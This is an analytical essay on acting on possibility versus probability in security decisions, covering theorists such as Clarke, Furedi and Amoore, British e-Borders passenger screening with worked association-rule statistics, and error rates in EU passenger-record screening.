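# Acting on possibility instead of probability in security decisions, from border screening to AI catastrophe

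## What it means to act on a possibility instead of a probability

Possibilistic reasoning means deciding by what could happen, or what nobody can rule out, while giving little or no weight to its likelihood. Probabilistic reasoning means deciding by both how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. Several scholars argue that governments moved from probability towards possibility after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when officials increasingly treated an imaginable harm as reason enough to search a traveller or start a war. Some writers regard acting on possibilities as a failure of reason, while others think it is sometimes the right response to ignorance. The same dispute now arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers and companies have to decide what to do about catastrophes that have never happened.

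### One bag, two guards

A museum guard who finds an unattended bag can clear the building, or keep it open while a colleague looks for the owner. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bomb would do £50 million of harm, with deaths counted in money, and that clearing the building would prevent all of it but cost £20,000 in refunds and minor injuries.

A guard who reasons probabilistically multiplies the probability of the harm by its size to get the expected loss, then compares that with the cost of acting. If clearing the building costs £20,000 and a bomb would cause £50 million of harm, the guard clears the building only if the probability of a bomb is above 1 in 2,500. A guard who reasons possibilistically clears it if the bag could hold a bomb, however unlikely that is.

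| Probability that the bag holds a bomb | Expected loss | Guard who weighs expected loss | Guard who reasons possibilistically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £50,000 | Clears the building | Clears the building |
| 1 in 10,000 | £5,000 | Keeps it open | Clears the building |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £50 | Keeps it open | Clears the building |
| Nobody can say | No figure | The sum gives no answer | Clears the building |

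Acting on possibility costs much more than acting on probability if unattended bags are common and bombs are rare. If there are a thousand unattended bags a year and one in a million contains a bomb, the guard who acts on possibility spends £20 million a year to avert an expected annual loss of £50,000.

A guard who weighs expected loss may also act on a tiny probability. If the bomb could do £50 billion of harm, the threshold for clearing the building would fall to 1 in 2.5 million, and this guard would clear it for a one-in-a-million bag. The possibilistic guard differs in having no threshold at all. In the last row of the table, the possibilistic guard has the better case, because a rule that needs a probability is of little use to someone who has none. Even there, the guard who weighs expected loss can try to judge whether the probability is above or below 1 in 2,500, which doesn't require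 an exact figure.

Now suppose the guard has a scanner that detects 99 percent of bombs and wrongly sounds on 1 percent of harmless bags. How likely an alarm is to be real depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of everything screened that is a real threat. If the base rate is one in a million, ten million bags contain ten bombs, and the scanner catches nearly all of them. It also sounds for about 100,000 harmless bags. Each of these alarms is a false positive, meaning a harmless person or object flagged as a threat. Roughly one alarm in 10,000 is real, and the expected loss behind an alarm is about £5,000. On these figures, a guard who weighs expected loss would not clear the building even after an alarm, but would look for a cheaper response, such as a second scan.

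### Probability, uncertainty and the meanings of "possible"

When a guard says there is a one-in-a-million chance that an unattended bag in a museum holds a bomb, the number can have different meanings. It can be a frequency, the share of all such bags that hold bombs, which someone with good records could check. It can also be the guard's degree of confidence that this bag holds one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) separates these two meanings and adds a third, how strongly the evidence supports a claim. For a single event with no precedent, the number can only be a measure of confidence or evidential support, however precisely the guard states it.

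In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight built a theory of profit on a related distinction. He used "risk" for cases in which people know, by calculation or from past experience, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, and "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is close to unique. House fires are a risk in this sense, and an insurer can pool them. Security officials who worry about an unprecedented attack face uncertainty, as do people who study AI catastrophe. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), analysts of AI catastrophe mostly express their uncertainty through narrative and multiple scenarios instead of explicit probabilities, which makes it hard to set risk thresholds or compare policies.

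Writers who favour possibilistic reasoning often rely on Knight, but he conceded much to those who reason from probabilities. He observed that someone facing a single isolated case expresses an opinion as a number of successes in a number of trials, then treats it like any other probability. He thought that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to how the person acts in that case.

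"Possible" is a looser word than "probable", and much of the disagreement depends on which sense a writer has in mind. In its weakest sense it means conceivable, as when a guard can imagine that a bag holds an explosive unknown to chemistry. A slightly stronger sense is "not ruled out", meaning that nothing the guard knows excludes a bomb. A still stronger sense is "consistent with what is known", meaning that someone has checked the idea against the available knowledge and found no conflict.

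The philosopher Joel Katzav has examined these senses for climate science. He defends possibilistic reasoning on the grounds that a badly founded probability can mislead more than a plain statement that something could happen. His example is the collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. Around 2010, the leading climate models could simulate a collapse this century only if modellers added about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of the amount that caused past collapses. Nobody knew how much this defect distorted the models' forecasts, so a probability based on them would have been unreliable by an unknown amount.

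Yet Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025), rejects "not ruled out" as the standard for action. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can't rule anything out, so this standard would give them unlimited possibilities. He imagines a six-year-old who thinks that the child next door has hacked an offline computer game and plays in it at night while the machine is switched off. Nothing the six-year-old knows about hacking excludes this. If we took such ideas seriously, there would be too many to reason about, and most could not really happen. Requiring consistency with everything known is too strict, because no climate forecast can pass so broad a test. Under Katzav's intermediate standard, a possibility deserves attention if nobody knows it to be false and if something like the actual circumstances and mechanisms could bring it about. An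 ordinary bomb in a museum bag passes this test easily, but the unknown explosive does not.

### Clarke's recommendation and Furedi's attack

The sociologist Lee Clarke recommends possibilistic thinking for extreme events, while Frank Furedi, also a sociologist, condemns it as a retreat from knowledge. The political geographer Louise Amoore uses the language of possibility to describe a way of governing in which authorities act on a range of imagined futures, however improbable.

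In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) objected that people have come to treat probability as the whole of rationality. He granted that society needs probabilistic thinking but warned against focusing on it so much that people overlook what is possible. He argued that large disasters are too few and too unlike one another to supply an "average event" or a meaningful distribution from which to estimate a probability. He also argued that, because almost any particular catastrophe is unlikely, a person who looks only at likelihoods will find every one of them safe to ignore. In a passage from the book reproduced in idiolect's *Probability/Possibility* (2005), he wrote that governments nearly always have an interest in avoiding possibilistic thinking and offering reassuring probabilities instead.

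Clarke's main example was Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005. Engineers had built the city's flood defences on the assumption that a storm above Category 3 was very improbable. In SSRC's *Worst Case Katrina* (2005), written about a week after the storm, Clarke quoted the commander of the Army Corps of Engineers as saying the Corps had been 99.5 percent assured that the defences would hold. Clarke took this as proof of what goes wrong when officials prepare for the probable storm but not the worst one.

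The example supports Clarke less than he thought. A probability of half of one percent is significant when a city is at stake. Applied to the 150 billion dollars of damage that Clarke gave as the latest guess, it comes to an expected loss of 750 million dollars, excluding deaths. An official who did that calculation would have had a strong argument for better levees without appealing to mere possibility. Officials had also considered the possibility of such a flood but did too little about it. Clarke's own essay describes an exercise in July 2004 in which federal and state agencies rehearsed a hurricane that sent water over the levees and forced more than a million people to leave.

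Furedi thinks the habit Clarke wants to encourage had already taken over. In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, Furedi (2009) argued that Western societies had lost confidence in their ability to know the future and had begun to treat ignorance as a reason for action. A probability gives people something to calculate, manage and reduce. The question "what can possibly go wrong?" gives them nothing comparable to work with, since the answer is always "everything". Once officials stop asking how likely a harm is, they fall back on intuition. They also tend to start expecting things that merely could happen.

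Terrorism is the more serious of Furedi's two main examples. In February 2002 a reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, whether he had evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and Rumsfeld replied that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Furedi found environmental campaigners using the same maxim against risk assessment, and concluded that a precautionary attitude need not produce caution. An attitude that can stop a new technology in environmental policy can start a war in security policy, because waiting for proof looks reckless. He borrowed a further objection from the political theorist David Runciman, that precaution is presented as a way of evaluating risks but exempts some of them from being weighed against anything.

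His other example is the millennium bug, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, consultants who sold repairs also spread alarm, and the predicted collapse did not come. This is weaker evidence than Furedi claimed, because we would expect a quiet New Year whether the danger was imaginary or the repairs worked. Telling these apart would require comparing repaired systems with unrepaired ones, which Furedi did not do. The bug was also a known defect with a known mechanism, and at least one of the forecasts he mocked, that 30 percent of companies would suffer a critical software failure, was a bad numerical estimate rather than a failure to make one.

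Clarke wrote that "if we imagine the future in terms of probabilities, then risks look safe", a claim Furedi called simplistic and inaccurate. Furedi is right about the method, since a low probability multiplied by a great harm can be alarming, as the levee arithmetic shows. Clarke's claim is more defensible if it is about how busy officials read a low probability.

Clarke gave his best reply to the charge of abandoning knowledge before Furedi made it. *Possibilistic thinking* (2008) presented the approach as a complement to probability that highlights consequences "while not ignoring their likelihood", and proposed conceptual tools to discipline it. Clarke had said much the same in the University of Chicago Press's *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, where he said that air passengers reasonably consider both how rarely aircraft crash and what happens when one does. Someone who reasons this way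 would not, like the museum guard, clear the building for every bag. The two men still disagree about institutions. Furedi says that officials who mix the two kinds of reasoning usually act on the worst case, and Clarke says that officials prefer comforting probabilities. Each has a real example, and the difference may lie in who has to pay. In New Orleans the worst case called for expensive levees, whereas in 2002 it supported a war that President Bush was already advocating.

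Furedi's attack also leaves out the harm that waiting can do. In *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, Derbyshire (2026) notes that in spring 2020 the British government modelled the spread of COVID-19 before it imposed a strict quarantine. The models underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, and Derbyshire cites an estimate that acting one week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. He blames the habit of calculating expected values from whatever is known at the time. One could equally blame a poor calculation, since allowing for a wide range of transmission rates would have shown a large expected loss from delay. His more general objection is harder to answer. Calculating an expected loss requires a complete list of outcomes, and no list is complete. An analyst can add an entry for "everything we have not thought of", but has no basis for giving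 it a probability.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts that problem but does not conclude that any possibility is reason enough to act. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), he judged that standard risk analysis had little to offer the debate on nanotechnology because its tools suited other kinds of issue. *Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies* (2011) proposes a way to examine what Hansson calls mere possibility arguments. One looks for possibilities that point in the opposite direction, checks whether science can refute or sharpen any of them, and asks whether the feared effect is new, unlimited in space and time, or a disturbance of a complex system. The first step already creates a difficulty for the possibilistic guard, because a second bomb might be waiting in the street where the evacuated crowd will stand. Nobody can exclude that either, so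 a guard who acts on whatever nobody can exclude would have to both clear the building and keep everyone inside.

### Possibilistic licences and four questions

Officials seldom say which rule they followed, and either kind of guard can write a number in the logbook. Suppose the possibilistic guard writes that the risk of an explosion is one in a million and clears the building. This looks like an estimate, but the guard would have done the same at one in a billion. The entry is a possibilistic licence, meaning a statement, sometimes in the form of a number, that officials use to authorise action because a harm is possible, when a different number would have led them to authorise the same action. The test has to use a number so low that the expected loss would no longer justify clearing the building, since a guard who weighs expected loss would also act the same way at 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000.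 A licence is not always a mistake, because "it could happen" may be an honest and sufficient reason to act when the precaution is minor and nobody can estimate the danger.

Four questions help show which guard a real authority resembles, and whether it has good reason to. Would a different probability estimate have changed the decision? Does anyone count the errors? Does anyone weigh the downsides of acting? What evidence would lead the authority to end the measure?

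Counting errors means counting both the bombs missed and the harmless bags flagged. The second count is easier to neglect, because a missed bomb is obvious once it explodes, while a visitor wrongly turned away goes home and the mistake may go unnoticed. The harm from acting includes harm to people other than the authority, such as the crowd in the street. An authority can count the refunds and injuries without knowing how common bombs are or putting a probability on the danger.

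Rumsfeld's maxim is sound when nobody has searched, because finding nothing is then no evidence of absence. It is unsound after a search that would probably have found the thing. If the museum's scanner detects nothing, the probability of a bomb falls from one in a million to about one in a hundred million. A guard who weighs expected loss can use that result. The possibilistic guard will keep clearing the building until somebody opens the bag, because the scanner misses one bomb in a hundred and a bomb is therefore still possible.

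## British border screening and Amoore's politics of possibility

e-Borders was a British government programme, begun in 2003, for collecting data on passengers before they reached the border and picking out the ones whom officers should stop. Its designers wanted officers to find dangerous people whose names were on no list, among roughly a hundred million arrivals a year. In 2009 Louise Amoore interviewed some of the people who were building the system. It became a leading example in her argument that security authorities have moved from probability to possibility.

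Airlines and other carriers supplied two kinds of data. Passport data gave a traveller's name, date of birth, nationality and document number, which officials compared with watch lists of people already of interest. Booking data came from the carriers' reservation systems and could include up to 40 items, such as the method of payment, the travel agent and the seat. Officials used it to look for people they had never heard of, applying association rules of the form "if these data items occur together, then flag", which do not identify causes.

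### From a booking to a flag

Amoore (2011), in *Data derivatives*, describes an "offline team" of mathematicians, software designers and computer scientists who wrote and revised the screening rules in a London office, in rapid exchanges with immigration, customs, police and counter-terrorism officers. The team discussed what age range to apply on the route that drug couriers used, whether a seating pattern mattered when combined with a one-way ticket, and whether a risk score above 50 percent was a useful sign at a certain time of day. The software then compared each passenger's booking with the finished rules and showed a score or coloured flag to officers at the border, who would stop, question or search the passenger.

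Amoore gives three examples of possible rules. Under the first, officers detain a passenger who has previously travelled to Pakistan, stayed more than three months and flown on a ticket that a third party paid for. Under the second, they search a passenger who paid cash and chose a certain meal on a certain route. Under the third, they question two people who travel on tickets bought with the same credit card but sit apart. She does not present these illustrations as extracts from the Home Office's rulebook, but the method was real. *‘Exporting the border’?*, John Vine's inspection of e-Borders as the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, described software that compared booking data with rules drawn from intelligence and showed operators the passengers who matched most closely.

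The Home Office tested the idea in Project Semaphore, a pilot commissioned from IBM in late 2004. In July 2005 four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport system. The prime minister, Tony Blair, asked for Semaphore to cover flights between Pakistan and London, and in Amoore's account this added a new person of interest to the rules, "the British citizen of Pakistani origin". Some evidence supported the request, since two of the bombers had been to Pakistan the winter before. But it also put people flying home from visiting relatives under suspicion because of what a handful of others had done.

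Another rule flagged a passenger if a third party had bought them a one-way ticket less than five days before the flight. It produced clusters of false positives on ski routes, because insurance companies book such tickets to bring injured holidaymakers home. The team added the flight route to the rule so that it no longer flagged such bookings on those routes.

### Association, derivatives and a norm that moves

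Amoore starts from the fact that a rule connects data items without explaining them. Paying in cash, for example, does not make someone a smuggler. She cites a 2006 review by a US Inspector General, which noted that an association found by data mining does not imply direct causation. Each item in a booking may be innocent on its own, but the combination raises suspicion.

Amoore calls the resulting flag or score a data derivative, by analogy with financial derivatives. A financial derivative is a contract whose value depends on an asset the holder need not own, such as a share or a mortgage. Traders can split off one attribute of the asset, such as the risk that a borrower will default, and sell it alone. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sliced and rebundled mortgage debt so thoroughly that buyers paid little attention to house prices or to whether borrowers could repay. A risk flag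 is also only loosely connected to the passenger. The software infers it from fragments of a booking and can then discard the fragments, while the flag goes to an officer who acts on it. In her view, the flag concerns "what can be imagined and inferred about who we might be" more than anything the passenger has done.

The comparison with financial derivatives does not hold in one respect. Many derivatives have a settlement date, when the price of the underlying asset determines who was right and who has to pay. A risk flag is checked against the facts only if an officer searches the passenger and somebody records the result. Without that check, the flag is even further removed from the facts than the mortgage securities were, because those eventually failed in public.

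The next part of the theory is the mobile norm. The border rules allowed what counted as normal to vary with the route, the day and the hour, whereas a school test or a growth chart holds everyone to one standard. The deputy director of e-Borders told Amoore that an anomaly would be self-evident only "on this particular day, at this particular time, in this moment". He described a customs officer reading pages of data on sea routes. A cash ticket for a journey through several ports looked suspicious until the officer recognised a contract seaman on his way home. The deputy director said the programme aimed to automate and encode that kind of intuition.

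Amoore (2013), in *The Politics of Possibility*, reused the 2011 article as the chapter on risk and extended its argument to cyber crime, floods and financial collapse. She also gave more weight to intuition. In It's Her Factory's *Aesthetics and Horizon in Possibilist/Post-Probabilist Neoliberalisms*, the philosopher Robin James quotes the book on "guesswork, gut feelings, and instincts" and on "imaginable, if not strictly calculable, possibilities". Security analysts lay out many such possibilities side by side, in what the book calls an array, and an official can act on any of them without first deciding which is most likely. *Security and the incalculable* (Amoore, 2014) uses the mathematician Alan Turing's distinction between intuition and ingenuity to explain how the two combine. Intuition reaches towards a possible solution, and ingenuity arranges the propositions that lead to it.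 Amoore concluded that rules that arrange propositions in this way are always political, because somebody chooses the arrangement and it affects people.

Amoore draws much of her framework from three theorists. She takes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault the idea that modern security lets people and goods circulate and manages the varying risks among them, instead of making everyone conform to one model. She takes from the philosopher Brian Massumi the idea that pre-emption brings the consequences of a future event into the present, whether or not the event ever happens. Her contrasting case, the insurer, comes from François Ewald, who wrote on insurance and precaution. Insurers collect many past cases and sort people into settled categories by profession, neighbourhood or health.

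Massumi's idea leads to Amoore's most provocative claim, that a border authority using such rules is indifferent to whether the event occurs. Unlike a forecaster who predicts an attack, an official who stops a passenger because of what might happen has made no prediction that a quiet day could refute. Amoore argues that false positives do no damage either, because the team feeds them back into the rules. She writes that they can never be errors "in the terms of the derivative", and gives the ski passengers as an example. Critics therefore achieve little by pointing to mistakes, and she would have them examine what happens in the room where the team writes the rules. Following the philosopher Jacques Derrida, she holds that an officer who reads a flag and responds has not made a decision. The choices came earlier, when somebody settled which items to combine and how severe a response they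 deserved.

### Why she thinks privacy law misses the harm

Data protection law gives identifiable people rights over the data that others hold about them. By 2011 regulators had used it to cut from 34 to 19 the number of booking fields that European airlines sent to the United States, and Canada's privacy commissioner had ruled that airlines should filter out meal choices because they hint at a passenger's culture. Amoore thinks neither measure addressed the main problem, because a flag depends on links among whatever items remain, and the authority can discard those items afterwards. One designer told her that the team refining the rules worked on anonymous records and might know everything about a traveller except their name.

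Her short essay *Security and the claim to privacy* takes this further. The European Union and the United States had agreed to remove identifying details from booking records after six months. Nobody could then trace a journey to the person who made it, but the journey could still help shape a rule that officers would apply to somebody else. For Amoore, the harm is what such rules do to "associational life", by which she means the ties people form with others and the futures those ties leave open. An authority could protect everyone's data perfectly and still restrict people's lives through what it inferred.

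The history of e-Borders supports this argument less than she might have expected, because limits on data collection mattered a great deal. The National Audit Office's *E-borders and successor programmes* (2015), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, records that the Home Office promised the European Commission not to collect booking data on journeys within the EU until EU legislation allowed it. In September 2015 the Home Office was collecting booking data on only 20 percent of journeys to and from the UK, and no rule could flag a passenger whose booking it never received. Her argument holds better for the journeys the data covered, where a traveller might have every record corrected or deleted and still match a rule based on other people's data.

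### Support, confidence and lift

Amoore's 2013 book is subtitled *Risk and Security Beyond Probability*. Whether border rules are beyond probability depends partly on how association rules work. Retailers use these rules to find goods that customers buy together, and analysts judge a rule by three ratios. Let A be a pattern in a booking, B an outcome such as carrying contraband, N the number of passengers, and n(…) the number who fit the description in brackets.

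- Support = n(A and B) / N, the share of all passengers who have both the pattern and the outcome.
- Confidence = n(A and B) / n(A), the share of passengers with the pattern who also have the outcome.
- Lift = confidence / (n(B) / N), which compares that share with the base rate of the outcome.

Suppose, with invented numbers, customs officers search all 1,000 passengers on a set of flights. The pattern is the one from the ski routes, a one-way ticket that a third party bought less than five days before travel.

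| Passengers | Number | Carrying contraband |
|---|---|---|
| With the pattern, on a ski route | 30 | 0 |
| With the pattern, on another route | 10 | 4 |
| Without the pattern | 960 | 16 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 |

Of the 40 passengers with the pattern, 4 are smugglers. The support is 4 in 1,000, or 0.4 percent, and the confidence is 4 in 40, or 10 percent. Since 2 percent of all passengers carry contraband, the lift is 5, so a passenger with the pattern is five times as likely to be a smuggler as a passenger picked at random. The offline team then adds the condition that the flight must not be on a ski route.

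| Rule | Support | Confidence | Lift | Harmless passengers flagged | Smugglers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern on any route | 0.4% | 10% | 5 | 36 | 16 |
| Pattern, except on ski routes | 0.4% | 40% | 20 | 6 | 16 |

Confidence is a conditional frequency, the share of people with this pattern who have turned out to be smugglers. Insurers use the same kind of fact to set premiums. An officer who searches people when the confidence is high enough is reasoning probabilistically, and anyone who doubts the rule can check it against the next thousand passengers.

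Lift gives a precise meaning to association without cause, because it is the same in both directions. Of the 20 smugglers, 4 have the pattern, or 20 percent, compared with 4 percent of all passengers, so the lift is again 5. This figure does not show whether smuggling leads people to book this way, booking this way leads to smuggling, or something else causes both. But a method can use probability without making a causal claim. Insurers, for example, set premiums without knowing why one postcode has more burglaries than another.

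The mobile norm also looks familiar in these terms. A cash ticket for a journey through several ports may be rare among all travellers but common among seamen going home. The customs officer who let the seaman pass had switched from comparing him with all travellers to comparing him with other seamen, which a statistician would call conditioning on more information. Insurers do the same whenever they add a question to a form. The speed may be new, if a team can redraw the groups from one day to the next.

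The ski case also counts against the claim that false positives are never errors. The team could improve the rule only because somebody noticed that it was flagging injured skiers and treated this as a fault. In the invented table, the change removes 30 false positives and quadruples the confidence. Amoore's claim is easier to defend if she means that the correction does nothing for the people whom officers have already stopped. A skier with a broken leg who spent an hour answering questions helped improve the rule and got nothing in return, and a count kept only to improve the rule may never include that hour as a harm.

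### When the data contain no attackers

All of this needs the last column of the first table, which records who was carrying contraband. Customs officers can fill it in by opening bags. Counter-terrorism officers have almost nothing to put there, because attackers are so rare that millions of bookings may contain none. With no known attackers in the data, every rule has a confidence of zero and an undefined lift, because the lift would be zero divided by zero.

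A single known attacker makes the numbers look better than they are. If n(B) is 1 and the attacker had the pattern, confidence is 1/n(A) and lift is N/n(A). Among 100 million passengers, a pattern that the attacker shared with a million of them has a lift of 100, and a meal choice that he shared with only a thousand has a lift of 100,000. Lift then measures only how rare a trait is, so the rarest detail in the attacker's booking gets the highest score, however trivial it is. A few more cases help only a little. *Security and the claim to privacy* describes a new search profile based on three men whom American screening had failed to stop in 2009 and 2010, including the one who tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. The profile covered operatives with British or American passports or visas who had visited South Asia and returned to the United States within a certain period. Bookings don't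 record who is an operative, and without that word the description fits a vast number of ordinary travellers.

When outcomes are missing, designers can look for unusual bookings instead. This is still statistics, but it measures rarity, which has little to do with danger, as the injured skiers show. The other option, which e-Borders relied on, is to ask experienced officers which patterns worry them. This changes the second half of the rule. In a mined rule it is an observed outcome, such as contraband, while in the rules that Amoore quotes it is an instruction to flag, search or detain. Data can show how often a mined rule is right, but the justification for an instruction has to come from outside the data.

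So her thesis is wrong about the mathematics, but it still holds as an account of authority. When there are too few known attackers to learn from, people have to judge which patterns suggest a threat. Software then applies that judgement to everyone, and the flag doesn't show the officer how weak the link between pattern and threat may be. The same essay points out that someone weighing probabilities might discount an unverified fragment of information, but that the uncertainty of each fragment is harder to see once a computer has combined several. She also doesn't deny that the system calculates, since the first chapter of the book is subtitled "Probabilities for a World of Possibility". Her thesis applies much less to smuggling, where every search produces an outcome to learn from.

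An official who weighs expected loss could still use a rule that rests on judgement. Suppose, with invented figures again, that one passenger in ten million is an attacker, and that officers believe passengers who fit a pattern are a hundred times more likely to be one. The chance that a flagged passenger is an attacker is then 1 in 100,000. If an attack would do £50 million of harm, the expected loss behind each flag is £500. That would justify a few questions costing £20, provided they would expose the attacker, but not a detention costing £1,000. The difference matters for Amoore's examples, which range from questions to detention. The calculation leaves out the harm of repeated stops, which her account brings into view. If the pattern is travel to Pakistan, officers will question the same families year after year, and the harm of that is more than £20 multiplied by the number of stops.

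Vine's inspection shows both situations inside one system. Vine reported that rules-based targeting led to 26 interceptions and to seizures worth more than £16 million between April and December 2012. This is evidence that some smuggling rules worked, but he didn't report how many passengers the rules had flagged, so nobody can calculate the confidence. During the London Olympics that summer, police ran a counter-terrorism profile at three airports. It matched 27 people, and Special Branch officers intercepted 19 of them on arrival. Officials told the inspectors that such targeting had been very successful, but the report does not mention a single arrest, charge or discovery among the 19. It also gives no estimate of how likely a matching passenger was to be a terrorist, so no number could have changed the decision. If officials meant that the targeting succeeded because it stopped people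 who fitted the profile, this is the indifference to events that Amoore describes.

### Designers' accounts and the passport desk

Reviewers received the book warmly. The publisher's page quotes Colin Koopman, who called it "empirically engaged", and Maj Grasten, who called it "very empirically rich", though publishers naturally select praise. Marijn Hoijtink reviewed it for the philosophy journal *Krisis* in *Risk, Commerce, Authority* (2014). Hoijtink studies the convergence of security and commerce, which is also a large theme of the book, since Amoore traces border software back to retailers, casinos and insurers.

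James's reading in It's Her Factory is broadly sympathetic but raises a difficulty for the contrast between possibility and probability. People's sense of what looks out of place comes from habits formed by past experience, so a method that relies on gut feeling reintroduces past patterns, even if nobody has counted them. An experienced customs officer's hunch is a rough summary of earlier cases, including any bias in whom the officer chose to stop. It differs from a conditional frequency mainly in that nobody else can inspect it. James adds that the people who look out of place will tend to be those for whom the setting was not designed, which suggests that they are likely to suffer most from the errors.

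Another weakness is the evidence from Amoore's 2009 interviews with software designers and a consultant in London, e-Borders officials at Heathrow, and IT suppliers and European Commission officials in Brussels. The interviews are excellent evidence of how designers think, particularly that their rules contain intuition, but poor evidence of how a system performs. Several of the speakers were selling the technology, and most were describing something unfinished. For example, the consultant who said that the results of a complex analysis would appear on the screens of a thousand border staff was describing a plan.

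Inspectors found that passport officers at the border had no access to Semaphore. Vine found that the national targeting centre emailed alerts to the ports, sometimes with a telephone call, and that managers then passed them on in briefings or handed slips of paper to the desks. At Heathrow's Terminal 5, more than 90 percent of routine immigration alerts never reached the officers checking passports. The targeting centre's guidance also left individual operators to decide whether to issue an alert. Because so many people could ignore, delay or lose a flag, it is hard to maintain that flags abolished human decisions.

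Most of these alerts came from watch lists, although Amoore had written that the search for unknown threats was so overwhelming that officials rarely heard the alert from a watch list. In the first nine months of 2012, the system led to 2,200 arrests of people the police already wanted. The automated rules needed booking data, so they could reach only about 7 percent of passenger journeys. In March 2013, 11 carriers supplied this data voluntarily, covering 16.2 million journeys a year. Passport data covered 142 million, or 65 percent of the total. Officers in separate targeting teams also searched the booking systems of around 40 carriers by hand.

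The inspection also casts doubt on how well the authorities learned from their mistakes. To refine a rule, they needed staff at the port to report what happened to the passenger. Vine's team sampled 33 immigration alerts. In nine of them, Heathrow had reported that officers never met the passenger, but a records check showed that eight of those nine passengers had been through passport control. Ports had sent no feedback on 6 of 16 customs alerts. Over ten months, staff who could not keep up deleted 649,000 possible matches with customs records, nearly three quarters of the total, without reading them. These were watch-list cases, but the rules ran in the same system and would have depended on feedback from the same ports. The ski correction shows that errors could improve a rule, but at this stage of the programme many errors left no record to learn from.

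### What became of e-Borders

The Home Office signed a contract for the full system with the American defence company Raytheon in November 2007 and ended it in July 2010, blaming missed milestones. Arbitrators ruled the termination unlawful and awarded Raytheon £224 million. The High Court set that ruling aside, and the two sides settled for £150 million in 2015. The National Audit Office put total spending on e-Borders and its successors at £830 million or more by March 2015. It found that the July 2005 bombings and the approaching Olympics had led the Home Office to set an unrealistic timetable. Officials had drawn confidence from the Semaphore pilot, which led to arrests early on but did not fully test how to handle booking information, which the rules depended on.

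The original case for the programme listed £884 million of costs to government and £314 million of financial benefits. National security benefits, which officials found harder to quantify, had to justify the remaining £570 million. An official weighing expected loss would at least have asked how many attacks the system had to prevent to be worth the money, though the decision was not necessarily a bad one. Costs to others received little attention. In 2006 the Home Office expected carriers to spend less than £5 million a year on supplying data, but by 2009 the carriers' own estimate was about £100 million.

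The Home Office's spending bought what the National Audit Office called valuable new capabilities, including a power to stop dangerous passengers before they travelled. The department used this power against 355 people in the year to July 2015. The auditors said there was little information on how effective the new capabilities were. According to Computer Weekly's *National security ‘not affected’ by failed e-Borders programme, says Home Office*, officials denied that the failure had put national security at risk and said the programme had delivered value for money.

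A successor programme began in 2014 and was due to replace Semaphore by March 2019, but it missed that date too. The National Audit Office's *Digital Services at the Border* (2020) reports that in July 2019 the Home Office decided to keep and improve Semaphore, which was by then well over a decade old. It also took the tools for checking people and goods according to risk out of the programme and gave the work to another team. Police and other agencies had wanted these tools to identify unknown threats. The other team planned to deliver them by 2023–24, some twenty years after the Home Office first set out to identify such threats in advance.

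## European passenger screening and the court ruling on self-learning systems

The European Union has built a system similar to e-Borders across its member states and published some of the error figures that Vine's inspection lacked. The law behind it dates from April 2016 and applied in Britain until the end of January 2020. In 2022 the EU's highest court upheld the law, but interpreted it as excluding self-learning software and requiring the authorities to produce evidence for much of what they do.

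### What airlines send and who reads it

*Directive (EU) 2016/681 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires airlines to send the passenger name record (PNR), the booking data that e-Borders also used, for everyone on a flight into or out of the EU. Airlines need not collect anything they don't already hold. They send the data 24 to 48 hours before departure, and again once boarding has closed, to a passenger information unit that each member state runs for this purpose. The unit may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime, defined as offences on a fixed list that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

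The unit's software can compare each booking with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and with "pre-determined criteria", which are rules of the kind e-Borders used. The criteria are meant to find people whom nobody suspected before. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), a review of the directive's first two years, gives the example of passengers on a drug-trafficking route who bought their tickets at the last moment and paid cash. Other warning signs were a travel agency that traffickers were known to use, a route longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, and luggage that did not suit the length of the stay. The directive requires the units to write criteria that wrongly identify as few innocent people as possible.

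A staff member must review every match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. Those authorities may not make a decision that significantly affects a passenger based only on the automated match. Under the directive, the unit keeps each record for five years but masks names, contact details and other identifying information after six months.

### How many flags were wrong

In 2019 the software flagged 0.59 percent of passengers, and after review the units passed on 0.11 percent. The figures for 2018 were 0.25 and 0.04 percent. For every million passengers, that gives:

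| Year | Flagged by software | Passed on after review | Dropped at review | Share of flags dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,500 | 400 | 2,100 | 84% |
| 2019 | 5,900 | 1,100 | 4,800 | 81% |

The Court of Justice later said that at least five in six matches were wrong in each year. That is correct for 2018 but slightly too high for 2019.

These percentages combine database matches with rule matches, so they don't measure how well the rules perform. The Commission's example of a false match, a passenger who has the same name as somebody on a list, doesn't involve the rules. The count also stops when the unit hands over the file, and a passenger whose file reaches the police may still be innocent. So if reviewers seldom drop a real offender, at least 81 percent of flags in 2019 were wrong. Staff in some countries complained that the police told them little about what happened next.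 The police cited confidentiality and unfinished investigations, and in one country they argued that national law gave them no basis for reporting back. The published figures also leave out offenders who flew without producing a match.

The European Commission interpreted the same numbers more favourably, arguing that such small percentages show the system is targeted and leaves honest travellers alone. The percentages do show that the system singles out few people, but software that picked 0.59 percent of passengers at random would single out just as few.

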